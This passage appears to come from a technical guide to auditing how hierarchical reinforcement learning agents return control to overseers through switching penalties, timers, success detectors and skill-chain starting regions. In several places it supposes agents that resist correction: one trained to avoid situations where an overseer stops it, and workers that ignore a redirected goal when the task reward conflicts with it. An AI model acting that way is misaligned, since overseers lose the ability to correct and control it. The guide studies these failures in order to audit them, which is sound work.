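This penalty is largest where the agent's values most strongly favour the current subroutine, which is a weakness for oversight that the table can't show. If the reward leaves out something the overseer cares about, such as a person in the room ahead, the agent may be least likely to stop in the states where the overseer most wants it to. Ammoura and colleagues also warn that errors in ranking the subroutines directly affect the penalty, and that old estimates can persist for a while after the environment changes.

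### When the goal moves

Ammoura and colleagues tested adaptation in Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 training episodes they moved the goal, and training continued for another 250. The ± figures are standard deviations across ten training runs:

| Success rate | Next-best-choice penalty | Fixed penalty, η = 0.02 | Duration-based penalty |
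|---|---|---|---|
| 250 episodes before the move | 99.2% | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| First 10 episodes after the move | 52% ± 27 | 18% ± 38 | 15% ± 27 |
| All 250 episodes after the move | 96.8% | 87.8% | 89.3% |

Results varied widely between runs. For the fixed penalty, the mean and standard deviation are possible only if one run succeeded in all ten episodes, one succeeded in eight, and the other eight runs succeeded in none. The new method's 34-point lead over the fixed penalty has a rough 95% interval of about 3 to 65 points, and the usual formula for that interval is unreliable with data this lopsided. The new method probably adapted faster, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

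It had also performed better before the move, so its agents may have learned better in general. Ammoura and colleagues report no holding times for Pinball, and without them readers can't tell whether shorter runs caused the faster recovery.

Slow adaptation is a reasonable proxy for slow correction if the overseer corrects the agent by changing its reward. The agent then has to learn from experience that its old behaviour is no longer rewarded, as it did when the goal moved, and this can take a long time. A Pinball episode lasts up to 10,000 steps, so an agent that failed ten times in a row spent 100,000 steps pursuing something that was no longer rewarded.

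The moved-goal test is a poor measure of how long a correction takes if the overseer can order a different subroutine. Switching subroutines requires the current one to hand back control but requires no learning, so the delay depends on how long that subroutine holds control. An agent could hand back control at every step and still take thousands of episodes to learn a new goal. Another could learn the goal quickly but make an overseer wait 500 steps within each episode. An emergency stop that acts at the next step doesn't depend on learning speed or holding time. The moved-goal test is a useful warning about rigid agents, but an auditor still needs to time actual orders.

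### Questions to ask about a switching penalty

A penalty could account for both the overseer's effort in reviewing hand-backs and the harm done while the overseer waits for one. The deliberation costs described here represent the agent's computation, the time needed to load memory, or the reward lost by switching. None of them penalizes the agent for making an overseer wait.

Research on commitment is moving closer to this problem. *When to Re-Commit* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language agents that choose how many actions to take before their next observation, balancing the cost of replanning against the errors that build up in the meantime. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* (2026) derives the best stopping probabilities when a deliberation cost competes with errors in the agent's model. In one of its cases, an outside input changes while a subroutine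 runs, but the agent observes it only when the subroutine ends. An overseer's instructions would fit that description, although the paper treats the input as a source of prediction error, not a channel for oversight.

A developer could add the cost of waiting directly. Suppose the agent pays η at each hand-back and, at each step, w times the number of steps since the last one. A run of D steps then costs

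η/D + w(D − 1)/2

per step, which is lowest at D = √(2η/w). With η = 0.02 and w = 0.0001, the best length is 20 steps. The agent would need a step counter in its state to learn this. Even then, a large enough reward could outweigh the charge, so this would encourage short runs without guaranteeing them. The formula is an illustration, and nobody appears to have tested such a penalty for oversight.

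For any penalty already in use, an auditor can ask:

- Who set it, and what were they trying to improve? Ammoura and colleagues chose the fixed penalties that performed best overall, which is fair in a comparison of methods but takes no account of an overseer.
- In what share of logged states is A between −η and 0? There, training tells the agent to carry on although its own estimates favour choosing again.
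- Does the agent pay for every hand-back or only for switches? If the aim is steady behaviour rather than less computation, charging only for switches would let the agent hand back control often at no cost.
- Does the penalty affect only β, or also the values that the upper level uses to choose?
- Has anyone changed η or the scale of the rewards since the last measurement of holding times?
- Does the agent pay when the overseer stops it? If so, training may teach it to avoid situations in which it gets stopped.
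- Does anything in the objective count the overseer's reviewing time or the harm done while the overseer waits?

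## Auditing hierarchies that return control on a timer or a success signal

A deliberation cost changes a learned stopping rule, which many hierarchies lack. In some of these, the designer sets a timer or adds a detector that ends a subroutine when its task is complete. In others, the upper level chooses a duration in advance. An auditor of these designs has to find out what the timer counts, how the detector fails, and whether the lower level follows a new command.

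### Managers that set tasks

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton proposed a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for completing them. Only the lowest level acts in the environment. They tested it in a maze divided into quarters, with each quarter divided again, down to single cells. A manager could order the level below to move into a neighbouring region or to search for the goal within the current one.

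Two principles limit what each level sees:

- **Reward hiding.** A lower level earns reward for doing what its manager ordered, even if the order was a mistake. It earns nothing for failing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's own goal.
- **Information hiding.** A lower level doesn't know what task its manager has received from above. The level above the manager doesn't know how the manager is carrying out that task, only whether it succeeded and at what cost.

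Reward hiding is attractive for oversight because a lower level trained this way earns no reward for finishing an old task after its manager has set a new one, but it also earns none for refusing a harmful order. Information hiding prevents an overseer who reads only the top level's commands from seeing the route the agent has chosen, so the audit log needs to include the commands at every level.

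Control returns to a manager only when the agent's state changes at that manager's level of detail. If a manager is choosing among quarters of the maze, the agent can wander inside one quarter indefinitely without returning control. Dayan and Hinton therefore note that the system needs a time-out for impossible orders, such as an order to search for the goal in the wrong region.

### How FeUdal Networks pass on a goal

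*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* adapted this idea to neural networks with one manager and one worker. At every step:

1. A shared network processes the observation, and the manager turns the result into a latent state s, a list of numbers that it has learned to use as a description of the situation.
2. The manager outputs a goal g, which is a direction in the space of latent states.
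3. The system adds up the last c goals and passes the sum through a learned linear map φ, which produces a shorter list of 16 numbers, w.
4. The worker computes a matrix U with one row per action. The action probabilities are softmax(Uw), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.

The manager learns which directions lead to reward. If an episode goes better than expected, training turns the goal at step t towards the direction in which the latent state moved over the next c steps, and away from it if the episode goes worse.

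The worker receives an intrinsic reward for moving in the directions that the manager set:

rᴵ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

The cosine is 1 when the state moves exactly in the goal's direction, 0 when it moves at right angles to that direction, and −1 when it moves the opposite way.

The experiments used a horizon of c = 10, which sets how far ahead the manager's goals point and how many of them the system adds together. It is not a holding time of ten steps, because the manager issues a new goal at every step.

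A new goal therefore takes effect gradually. If the manager has pointed north for at least ten steps and then switches to east, the sum of the last ten goals turns by 6 degrees after one step and 45 degrees after five, and reaches east after ten. If the manager instead switches from north to south, five old goals and five new ones cancel out after five steps. The map φ has no constant term, so w is zero at that point and every action is equally likely. An overseer who reversed the manager's goal could therefore briefly get random behaviour. This follows from the equations, but the paper doesn't test it.

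The step count also depends on the environment's settings. Each action in the Atari experiments lasted four game frames, so ten steps covered 40 frames. When the researchers transferred agents to a version without repeated actions, they multiplied c by four to keep the same horizon in game time.

### When the worker has other incentives

Training in FeUdal Networks has the worker maximize R + αRᴵ, where R is the environment's reward, Rᴵ is the reward for following the goal it is given, and α is between 0 and 1 in the experiments. Suppose that after the goal changes, continuing on the old course would give R = 0.5 and Rᴵ = 0, while turning toward the new goal would give R = 0 and Rᴵ = 1. With α = 0.2, continuing earns 0.5 and turning earns 0.2, so the worker does better by ignoring the new goal. Turning is better only if α is above 0.5.

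Because φ has no constant term, it can't replace the manager's goals with a fixed signal, and the paper concludes that the goal always influences the worker's actions. This guarantee is narrow because φ compresses a long goal into 16 numbers, so some different goals must produce the same w and the same action probabilities. The goal can also influence the worker's actions without the worker following it.

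The researchers removed parts of the design to see how much each contributed. They published the results as learning curves, without a table of scores:

| Change | Effect on game scores |
|---|---|
| Horizon c reduced from 10 to 1 | Worse, but less so than most other changes |
| Worker trained on intrinsic reward alone | Worse than the full design, but better than the alternative ways of setting goals |
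| Ordinary memory network for the manager, instead of one designed for long intervals | Failed almost completely |

The best α varied by game. In *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, scores rose with α, while in other games a value below 1 could be best. A developer who tunes α for score may therefore choose a worker that follows its manager less closely. The horizon result suggests that faster redirection lowers scores moderately, but reducing c to 1 changed both how far ahead goals pointed and how many goals the system added together. Scores might fall less in a design that sets goals ten steps ahead but uses only the latest one.

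One of the paper's demonstrations would make a good audit test. The researchers recorded goals during a submarine game, gave the worker one of them for a whole episode, and mapped where the submarine went. Different goals sent it to different areas, and one made it surface for air.

### Fixed goal periods in HIRO and HAC

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which comes closer to a plain timer. The upper level chooses a goal every c steps, whether or not the worker has reached the last one. The worker is rewarded only for closeness to the goal.

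HIRO's goals are changes in observable quantities, such as a robot's position, so an auditor can measure how close the worker came to reaching them. In FeUdal Networks, the goals are directions in a learned space, which an auditor has to interpret first. HIRO's goals also worked better in Nachum and colleagues' simulated maze, where a four-legged robot using them succeeded 99% of the time. A variant with learned goals never succeeded, although the researchers had to reconstruct that approach without its official code.

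HIRO's logged goal changes at every step, even when the upper level has made no new decision, because a fixed formula updates it as the robot moves. If the target is eight metres east and the robot moves one metre east, the formula changes the stored goal to seven metres east. An auditor should therefore count calls to the upper level instead of changes in the goal.

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents HAC, which combines a timer with a success signal. A subgoal ends when the agent reaches it or after H attempts. The researchers usually set H between 20 and 30 for two-level robot agents and at 10 for three-level ones. Despite the smaller H, a top-level goal can last longer in a three-level agent, up to 100 primitive steps, because each of the middle level's ten attempts can take ten steps.

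The success signal is useful only if the upper level sets reachable goals. During training, HAC tests 30% of subgoals by running the lower level without exploration noise and penalizing the upper level if the lower level misses. When Levy and colleagues removed these tests, upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in time. In an agent like this, the timer would trigger nearly all hand-backs, so an auditor should record what share of lower-level runs end in success. Penalizing every miss, including those caused by exploration noise, also worked badly, probably because it encouraged subgoals that were too close.

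HAC and HIRO both rewrite their training records, which can mislead auditors. HAC replaces a missed subgoal with the state the agent actually reached, and HIRO replaces old goals with ones that better explain what the lower level did. These changes help the upper level learn while the lower level is still changing, but they can hide the lower level's failures to follow its goals. In HAC's rewritten records, for example, the lower level reaches every subgoal. An audit therefore needs the original goals, logged when the upper level issued them.

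### Testing whether the worker follows a new goal

A timer limits how long the upper level has to wait before choosing again, but it doesn't ensure that the choice has any effect. Suppose two robots with ten-step timers are both heading east when their managers choose a target to the north. Both logs show a hand-back every ten steps, even though one robot turns within two steps and the other continues east for another 30.

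To tell these robots apart, an auditor can save the agent's full state at a hand-back, including any memory in its networks, and run it twice from there, once with the old goal and once with a new one. If the environment is random, the auditor needs to repeat each run. The auditor can measure how many steps pass before the actions differ, and how many before the agent starts moving towards the new goal.

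The test should include new goals that conflict with the task reward, since a worker with mixed incentives may follow only the goals that don't. The delay that matters to an overseer is the time until the worker hands back control plus the time it then takes to respond.

### Choosing a duration in advance

Some upper levels choose a duration together with the task. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), the upper level plays the dungeon game NetHack by setting weights on five rewards, such as those for exploring and eating. It also chooses how many steps the lower level pursues this mixture (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128), rather than using a learned termination function.

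This helps an overseer because no run can exceed 128 steps and, once a run starts, the overseer knows when it will end. But the upper level learns which duration to choose, so training can still shift holding times towards the shortest or longest durations. If the upper level chose all eight durations equally often, the average run would last about 32 steps, and an overseer arriving at a random step would wait about 43 steps for the next hand-back.

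The limit also counts the agent's actions, not in-game steps. Matthews and colleagues mention that three actions can make the character wait and heal for 99 in-game steps. In principle, a 128-action run could repeat this 42 times and cover more than 4,000 in-game steps.

After 40 billion training steps, these agents explored more of the dungeon than agents without a hierarchy. They also beat an earlier hierarchical method that used the same menu of durations but pursued one reward at a time. Matthews and colleagues didn't compare the menu with a fixed timer or a learned stopping rule, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing durations helped. They attribute the gain to better exploration rather than longer-term reasoning.

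An auditor should check how the training code discounts future rewards. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning*, point out that many methods discount once per upper-level choice, whatever its duration. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as 0.99 if the agent reaches it in one 100-step run, but as only 0.37 if it takes 100 one-step runs. The upper level can therefore reduce the discounted penalty by choosing short runs, without making the penalty any less likely. Matthews and colleagues remove this incentive by discounting per primitive step.

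### Dropping a goal that has become out of date

A duration chosen in advance can become wrong if something changes during the run. Bortkiewicz and colleagues extended HiTS, a method in which the upper level chooses both a goal and the time to reach it. In their version, the upper level also proposes a new goal at every step, based on the current state. It reuses the random exploration noise from when it chose the running goal, so that new noise alone can't make the two goals differ. If the proposed goal passes a test, it replaces the running goal.

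They tried two tests:

- **Value.** The proposal must have a higher estimated value than the running goal, by at least half the typical variation in those values.
- **Geometry.** Each goal implies a velocity, the distance and direction to the target divided by the time left. The two velocities must differ by more than the average of their speeds.

Both versions had clearly higher success rates than HiTS in two environments with random events. In one, a ship had to pass a drawbridge that opened at step 400, 500 or 600. In the other, moving platforms sometimes froze. The checks also raised success in two of the other five environments, neither of which had random events. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no final percentages.

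The researchers also measured how soon the agents changed goals after a random event, using five trained models per method and 500 episodes for each. At the drawbridge, many changes came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to move. The ship couldn't pass for the first 63 of those steps, so changing goals immediately would often have been useless. The delays were more spread out with the platforms, probably because a frozen platform doesn't always require a new plan immediately.

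An auditor can use the same method to measure how quickly an overseer's corrections take effect, by changing the upper level's instructions at random moments and recording when the running goal ends. The thresholds may delay some corrections. If the old and new goals imply the same speed, the geometry test replaces the old goal only when their directions differ by more than 60 degrees. An overseer who wanted the robot to turn 45 degrees to avoid someone would have to wait for the old goal to run out. Thresholds make sense for the agent's own changes of plan, but an overseer's orders should bypass them.

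### Timer, detector or forecast on a robot

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared three ways of returning control in a current type of robot system. A planner takes camera images and outputs short commands, such as "put the banana in the bowl". A second model, the controller, turns each command into movements of a two-armed robot.

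The controller handed back control after a fixed eight seconds, when a success detector judged the command complete, or after a time that the planner had estimated when it issued the command. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trials for each method on each type of task:

| Success rate | Short tasks | Long tasks | Tasks with indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |
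| Eight-second timer | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner's own estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |

The detector did best overall, and the planner's estimate did worst. On short tasks, the gap between the detector and the timer was within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that the estimates failed because the controller's behaviour is too variable for the planner to predict how long a command will take.

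The size of the detector's lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The paper reports the timer's score on long tasks as 52.4% in several places, but as 58.2% in a comparison of memory lengths that seems to use the same setup. The higher figure would erase the detector's lead on those tasks, but it matches another model's score exactly, so it may be a copying error. The detector's score of 80.9% on indirect instructions and its standard error are also identical to those of a different system that combined all the best settings.

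The detector, a vision-language model, also had an unrealistic advantage because it received privileged information from the simulator, including which objects were touching. A real robot would have to infer this from cameras or touch sensors. In a small test on a real robot, a system with an ordinary detector placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, compared with 9 for a simple hierarchy with a timer. The two systems differed in several other ways, so the test doesn't isolate the detector's contribution.

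For fixed timers, Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds. Longer intervals caused multi-step tasks to run out of time, while shorter ones generally improved performance but required more planner computation. Their recommendation applies to scenes where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, and they treat delays as unimportant. A robot working near people may need a much shorter interval, which the auditor can derive from how soon irreversible harm could occur.

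### What happens when the detector is wrong

Hu and colleagues also made the detector give wrong answers in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, false alarms were much more damaging than misses. After a false alarm, the planner treats the command as complete and moves on to the next one.

Misses are worse than false alarms for an overseer who acts at hand-backs, because a miss leaves the controller running. A false alarm returns control too early and wrongly logs a success, but it at least gives the overseer a chance to intervene.

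As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment probably understated the harm from misses because each error was independent of the last. Suppose a detector checks once per second and misses a completed task half the time. With independent errors, fewer than one command in 1,000 would continue through ten checks after completion. But if the robot's arm blocks the camera, the detector may give the same wrong answer at every check. If all its errors were like this, half of all completed commands would never end, although the average error rate would be the same.

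A subroutine that returns control only on success can run forever, even with a perfect success detector. If the banana rolls off the table and out of reach, the command can't succeed, so the detector correctly doesn't fire. Dayan and Hinton's impossible search raises the same problem, and the remedy is still a time-out.

### Choosing a method and testing it

For most systems, the evidence favours HAC's combination of a success detector and a timer, which returns control when either one fires. The detector avoids wasting time after a command is complete, and the timer limits the damage when the detector fails. Hu and colleagues didn't test this combination. If a detector hasn't been validated on the sensors the robot will use, a timer alone is safer, and it seems to have little downside on short tasks.

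A forecast is useful when an overseer needs to know in advance when control will next return. The forecast should have a firm upper limit, and the auditor should compare forecasts with actual completion times for each type of command.

The auditor can test all three by causing the failures deliberately, in simulation first:

| Method | Failure to cause | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Delay the planner's reply after the timer fires | The robot enters a state that the designers have chosen as safe, instead of continuing the old command |
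| Detector | Make it answer "no" at every check | The backup timer returns control |
| Detector | Make it answer "uncertain", the third answer available in Hu and colleagues' system | The same |
| Detector | Order the robot to pick up an object that isn't there | The same |
| Forecast | Replace the estimate with 10,000 seconds, or with no number at all | The upper limit applies |

For detectors, the auditor should report the error rate per check, the share of completed commands that the detector never recognizes, and the longest run of misses. Recordings from the real robot should include blocked cameras, poor lighting and dropped objects.

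The test with a detector that never fires needs to continue beyond the first hand-back. With an eight-second backup timer, control returns on schedule, but the planner may detect that the task is incomplete and issue the same command again. In a two-minute trial, the command could run 15 times. Each run would stay within the time limit, even though the robot spent the whole trial attempting something impossible. The system should count consecutive repeats of a command and alert a person after a set number.

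## Checking where subroutines may start and what can follow them

When a timer or a learned stopping rule returns control to the upper level, the upper level can choose only among the subroutines that may start in the current state. If the only one available is the one that just stopped, the upper level must pick it again, so the hand-back changes little. If none is available, the agent does whatever the programmer set as the default. An auditor therefore has to check each subroutine's initiation set (the states in which it may start) as well as its stopping rule.

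In the Four Rooms grid, exactly two of the eight subroutines can start in each cell, including the doorways. If an overseer forbids one of them, the upper level can start only the other.

Having too few alternatives can also disable the agent's own checks. If the running subroutine is the only one that can start in the current state, choosing again has the same value as continuing, so the option advantage is 0. A check that interrupts when the advantage is negative will then never interrupt, however badly the run is going.

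Option-critic agents let every subroutine start in any state. In *Options of Interest* (2020), Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of using gradient methods to learn initiation sets, the states where each subroutine may start. Such an agent can always start a subroutine, but the subroutine may not work from the current state. Other agents learn initiation sets and enforce them. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026), a classifier learns where each skill can start, and the upper level cannot choose a skill outside that region.

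### Building a chain backwards from the goal

Konidaris and Barto's skill chaining works in five steps:

1. The agent creates a subroutine whose target is the task's goal. The subroutine stops on reaching the target and earns a bonus for getting there.
2. For ten episodes the subroutine cannot run, but it learns from the agent's other experience.
3. The agent then begins to run it. If a run reaches the target within 250 steps, the states along the way count as good starting points. If not, the state where the run began counts as a bad one.
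4. A classifier learns to tell good starting points from bad ones. The states it accepts form the initiation set.
5. Once the classifier has settled, its region becomes the target of a new subroutine. The process repeats until the regions reach back to where the agent begins the task.

In Pinball tests averaged over 100 runs, agents that built their own subroutines did significantly better than agents without subroutines by episode 50, and they consistently found good solutions by episode 250. Agents given ready-made subroutines did well from the start, so the benefit came from the subroutines themselves and not from the process of building them.

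Because conditions in Pinball change abruptly at obstacles, Konidaris and Barto also limited each finished region to points within 0.1 of a successful example. Without such a limit, a classifier could accept a point on the wrong side of a wall.

The upper level doesn't have to follow the chain in order. It can skip a subroutine or choose single actions if that works better, so an auditor still needs a log to find out where subroutines hand back control.

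### Deep skill chaining

Bagaria and Konidaris (2020), in *Option Discovery using Deep Skill Chaining*, rebuilt the method with neural networks for simulated robots. Number the subroutines backwards, so that subroutine 1 reaches the goal. The stopping rule for each later one is then

βᵢ(s) = Iᵢ₋₁(s)

In words, a subroutine stops when the classifier for the next one accepts the current state. It also stops if it runs out of time:

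| Task | Longest episode | Time limit for one subroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Maze | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |
| Four Rooms with lock and key | 5,000 steps | 150 steps |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 500 steps | 150 steps |
| Ant-Maze (a four-legged robot) | 2,000 steps | 100 steps |
| E-Maze | 1,500 steps | 100 steps |

The published learning curves cover 20 runs per task, except Ant-Maze, which has five. Deep skill chaining outperformed option-critic and a non-hierarchical agent in all five tasks, although option-critic led early in two of them. Deep skill chaining also beat HAC, the method with subgoals and attempt limits described earlier, in four tasks and matched it in the lock-and-key task.

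In that task, the agent had to fetch a key before going to a lock. It built a subroutine to pick up the key even though it got no reward for doing so. The starting regions depended on whether the agent was holding the key, so an auditor who mapped them by location alone would get them wrong in some rooms.

These agents always have an option they can start, because their one-step "global option" may start in any state. The upper level can also choose any subroutine whose classifier accepts the current state, unless the agent is already at that subroutine's target.

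When one subroutine in a chain ends, the agent usually has few options for what to run next. For example, when it has just entered the starting region of the final subroutine, the subroutine that brought it there is at its target and can't start again, so the agent can normally choose only between the final subroutine and single actions. The method can build a branching tree for tasks with several routes, but it trains the branches to start in different places. A chain therefore returns control at useful points but leaves an overseer few alternatives.

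### When one boundary sets two rules

In a chain of subroutines, the classifier that determines where one subroutine may start also determines where the previous one stops, so an error in the classifier changes where the previous subroutine hands back control.

Suppose subroutine A parks a robot on its charger and works only within 10 metres, the range at which the camera can detect the charger. Subroutine B drives towards A's starting region from 18 metres away, at one metre per step:

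| Boundary of A's learned region | When B hands back | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 14 metres (too generous) | After 4 steps | A starts where it can't detect the charger, and probably fails |
| 10 metres (correct) | After 8 steps | A parks the robot |
| 6 metres (too cautious) | After 12 steps | A parks the robot, but B has held control for 4 extra steps |

B's own training data would not reveal the first error, because B succeeds by reaching its assigned region. Retraining A can also change B's holding times, even if B's network stays the same, so an auditor should then measure both again.

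*Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues, describes how such a change spreads. If A's region shrinks, B may end outside it and then has to learn to go further. B will fail more often while it learns, so its own region may shrink too, which moves the target of the subroutine before B.

Deep skill chaining limits this by freezing each classifier after a set period, but Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues point out that the agent may then be stuck with a poor estimate. A frozen classifier can also be based on very little evidence. In the Ant-Maze settings, the classifier learned from up to 750 states at the end of a single successful trajectory, with no later period of correction, although a subroutine had only 100 steps to reach its target. The agents still did well, but an auditor who found such settings would have good reason to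 test the regions the classifiers had learned.

Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues instead use two classifiers. A strict one marks states from which the subroutine almost certainly succeeds, and the previous subroutine must reach one of these states before it stops. A looser one also lets the subroutine start in less certain states, so that it can keep practising there. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, this change made chains more reliable. Adding policies that could aim at a chosen target state and planning with a learned model improved them further. The complete method needed at most a fifth as much experience as deep skill chaining. An auditor of such an agent should log both boundaries, because a state where the subroutine may start is not always one where the previous subroutine may stop.

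### Keeping starting regions up to date

The set of states where a subroutine can start tends to shrink during training. A failed run from inside this region pulls the boundary in, while a successful one barely moves it. Once a state is outside, the subroutine can't start there and gets little practice there, so the state is unlikely to be readmitted. The number of subroutines available when another hands back control can therefore fall without anyone choosing to reduce it.

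In 2023, Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues addressed this in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by keeping a running estimate of the probability that the subroutine, as currently trained, will reach its target from each state. The estimate moves towards 1 when the next state is the target, and otherwise towards the next state's estimate. It can determine where the subroutine may start, using a threshold of 0.5, or it can correct an ordinary classifier by giving old failures less weight. A failure early in training from a state where the estimate is now 0.9 counts a tenth as much as a fresh example.

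Both versions can also add a bonus that admits states where the subroutine has had few attempts or where its success rate is changing. This helps in training but lets the subroutine start where it may fail, so an auditor should check whether the bonus is still active in the deployed agent.

The researchers measured the classifier's accuracy with a method an auditor could copy. In Four Rooms and the first screen of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they reset the simulator to many different states and recorded whether the classifier would let each subroutine start. They then ran the subroutine whatever the classifier predicted, and compared the result with the prediction. The ordinary classifier became less accurate during training because the subroutines improved while the regions where it let them start stayed small. The new methods produced larger and more accurate regions.

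They also measured size because accuracy alone can mislead. A classifier that rejects every state is perfectly accurate for a subroutine that always fails.

Better regions also improved performance. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm chose among 250 starting positions before opening a door, flipping a lever or moving a slider. Most positions worked for the door, so random choice did nearly as well as the new methods. For the lever and slider, only the corrected classifier consistently produced success rates above 50%. In a maze for the four-legged robot, deep skill chaining failed with its ordinary classifier but succeeded with either new method. Each experiment had only four or five runs. The method applies only to subroutines with a definite target.

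### Preferences instead of boundaries

Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no initiation set with an interest function, which gives each subroutine a number in each state. The upper level multiplies its usual probability of choosing each subroutine by that number, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In Four Rooms, agents with interest functions and four subroutines reached the goal in roughly 100 fewer steps than option-critic agents, averaged over 70 runs. The upper level was fixed and, apart from the interest functions, chose at random. Each subroutine specialized in part of the map and mostly stopped in places that matched that part, while the option-critic subroutines did not specialize and stopped everywhere. In a T-shaped maze, agents with interest functions learned in about half the time.

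Agents with interest functions also adapted faster when the task changed. One experiment rewarded a simulated cheetah for running forwards and then backwards. A non-hierarchical agent did better at first, but the agents with interest functions reached the highest score after the change. One subroutine still ran forwards while the other had learned to run backwards, which would give an overseer two clearly different behaviours to choose between.

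Interest functions make availability harder to judge. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) notes that every subroutine can still start in every state. But if two otherwise equally likely subroutines have interest values of 0.9 and 0.001, the upper level will pick the second about once in 900 hand-backs. If an overseer removes the first, the second starts every time, in a state where it has had almost no practice. An auditor should count a subroutine as available in a state only if it has a reasonable chance of being chosen there and has passed a test there.

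Khetarpal and colleagues found that interest functions partly counteract both constant switching and single-subroutine dominance, although the functions weren't designed for this. This effect is limited because the interest function's update is proportional to the probability β that the running subroutine stops. If a dominant subroutine almost never stops, the agent learns almost nothing about which subroutine should start instead.

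### How failures add up along a chain

Suppose a task needs five subroutines in a row, and each succeeds 90% of the time. If the first failure ends the attempt, the agent finishes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Success rate of each subroutine | Success rate of the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% |

Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues use the same product to measure the reliability of a chain. The first row is relevant because 50% is a common standard. The 0.5 threshold mentioned above is one example. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) is another, and counts a subroutine as mastered once it succeeds in half of its last 100 runs. That milestone is reasonable for comparing learning methods, but five such subroutines with one attempt each would rarely finish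 a task.

The calculation has to use success rates from the states where the previous subroutine actually ends, and these are often lower than average. A subroutine that stops as soon as it enters the next subroutine's starting region ends at the region's edge. If the region contains every state with a success probability above 50%, the average inside might be 90% while the probability at the edge is close to 50%. Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues reduce this problem by aiming at states from which the next subroutine has already succeeded.

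The same problem occurs in robots whose skills are trained separately. In *MobiAgent* (2026), a robot picked up a can from the floor but finished with its arm raised and turned away from the bin it was carrying. The program that judged each skill counted this as a success because it checked only whether the can was in the gripper. The next skill started with the arm in that position and couldn't get the can over the bin's opening.

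### Where control goes after a failure

Suppose each of the five subroutines normally takes 40 steps, and the third gets stuck as soon as it starts, at step 80 of a 1,000-step episode:

| Design | Next hand-back | What can start then |
|---|---|---|
| Stops only on success | None before the episode ends, 920 steps later | – |
| 100-step limit, state still in the subroutine's starting region | Step 180 | The same subroutine again |
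| 100-step limit, state outside every region, single actions allowed | Step 180, and then after each action | One action at a time |
| 100-step limit, state outside every region, no single actions | Step 180 | Nothing, unless the programmer has provided a default |

In deep skill chaining, a run that times out can give an overseer more opportunities to act, because an agent outside all its learned regions has to choose its actions one at a time.

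If a failed subroutine can retry once with the same 90% chance of success, its success rate rises to 99% and the chain's to 95%. These figures are optimistic because the cause of the first failure often remains. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) describes a robot that could already open drawers but, in a longer task, kept adjusting its approach to a handle until the episode ended. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) recommends correcting the scene before resuming, instead of running the same skill again from a state it can't work from.

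Some time limits also set no maximum on how long a subroutine can run. One stopping rule that Klissarov and colleagues give for skill chaining ends an unsuccessful run with probability 1/H at each step. With H = 100, about 5% of unsuccessful runs last longer than 300 steps. Bagaria and Konidaris use a fixed limit instead.

In their method, the time limit also shapes the starting regions, because a run that times out marks its states as bad places to start. With a longer limit, a subroutine can succeed from further away, so its starting region may grow. The previous subroutine would then hand back control earlier. An auditor who sees a new time limit in the configuration file should test the previous subroutine as well as the one with the new limit.

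### Testing starts and gaps

For each hand-back in the log, the auditor can first count the subroutines that could start there, excluding single actions and the subroutine that just stopped. The same count is worth doing for states in the middle of runs, where an overseer might interrupt. If the count is zero, the agent has no real alternative to the subroutine it was running, and the auditor should report how much time the agent spends in such states.

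The next test follows Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues. The auditor resets a simulator to a range of states and runs each subroutine whether or not its classifier accepts the state. The auditor should report the two types of error separately. If the classifier accepts states where the subroutine fails, the region it accepts is too large and failures will follow hand-backs. If it rejects states where the subroutine would succeed, an overseer loses an alternative it could have used. With 100 independent runs and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

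Regions that were accurate at first can go out of date. Deep skill chaining freezes a classifier but continues to train the subroutine, so the auditor should compare the dates on which the two were last changed.

To find gaps in a chain, the auditor starts each subroutine from states where its predecessor stopped. If a skill succeeds 95% of the time from its training positions but 60% from these states, there is a gap between it and its predecessor, even if both skills pass their own tests. The auditor should separate the results by whether the predecessor's runs ended in success, a timeout or an error, since *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a skill can stop for any of these reasons.

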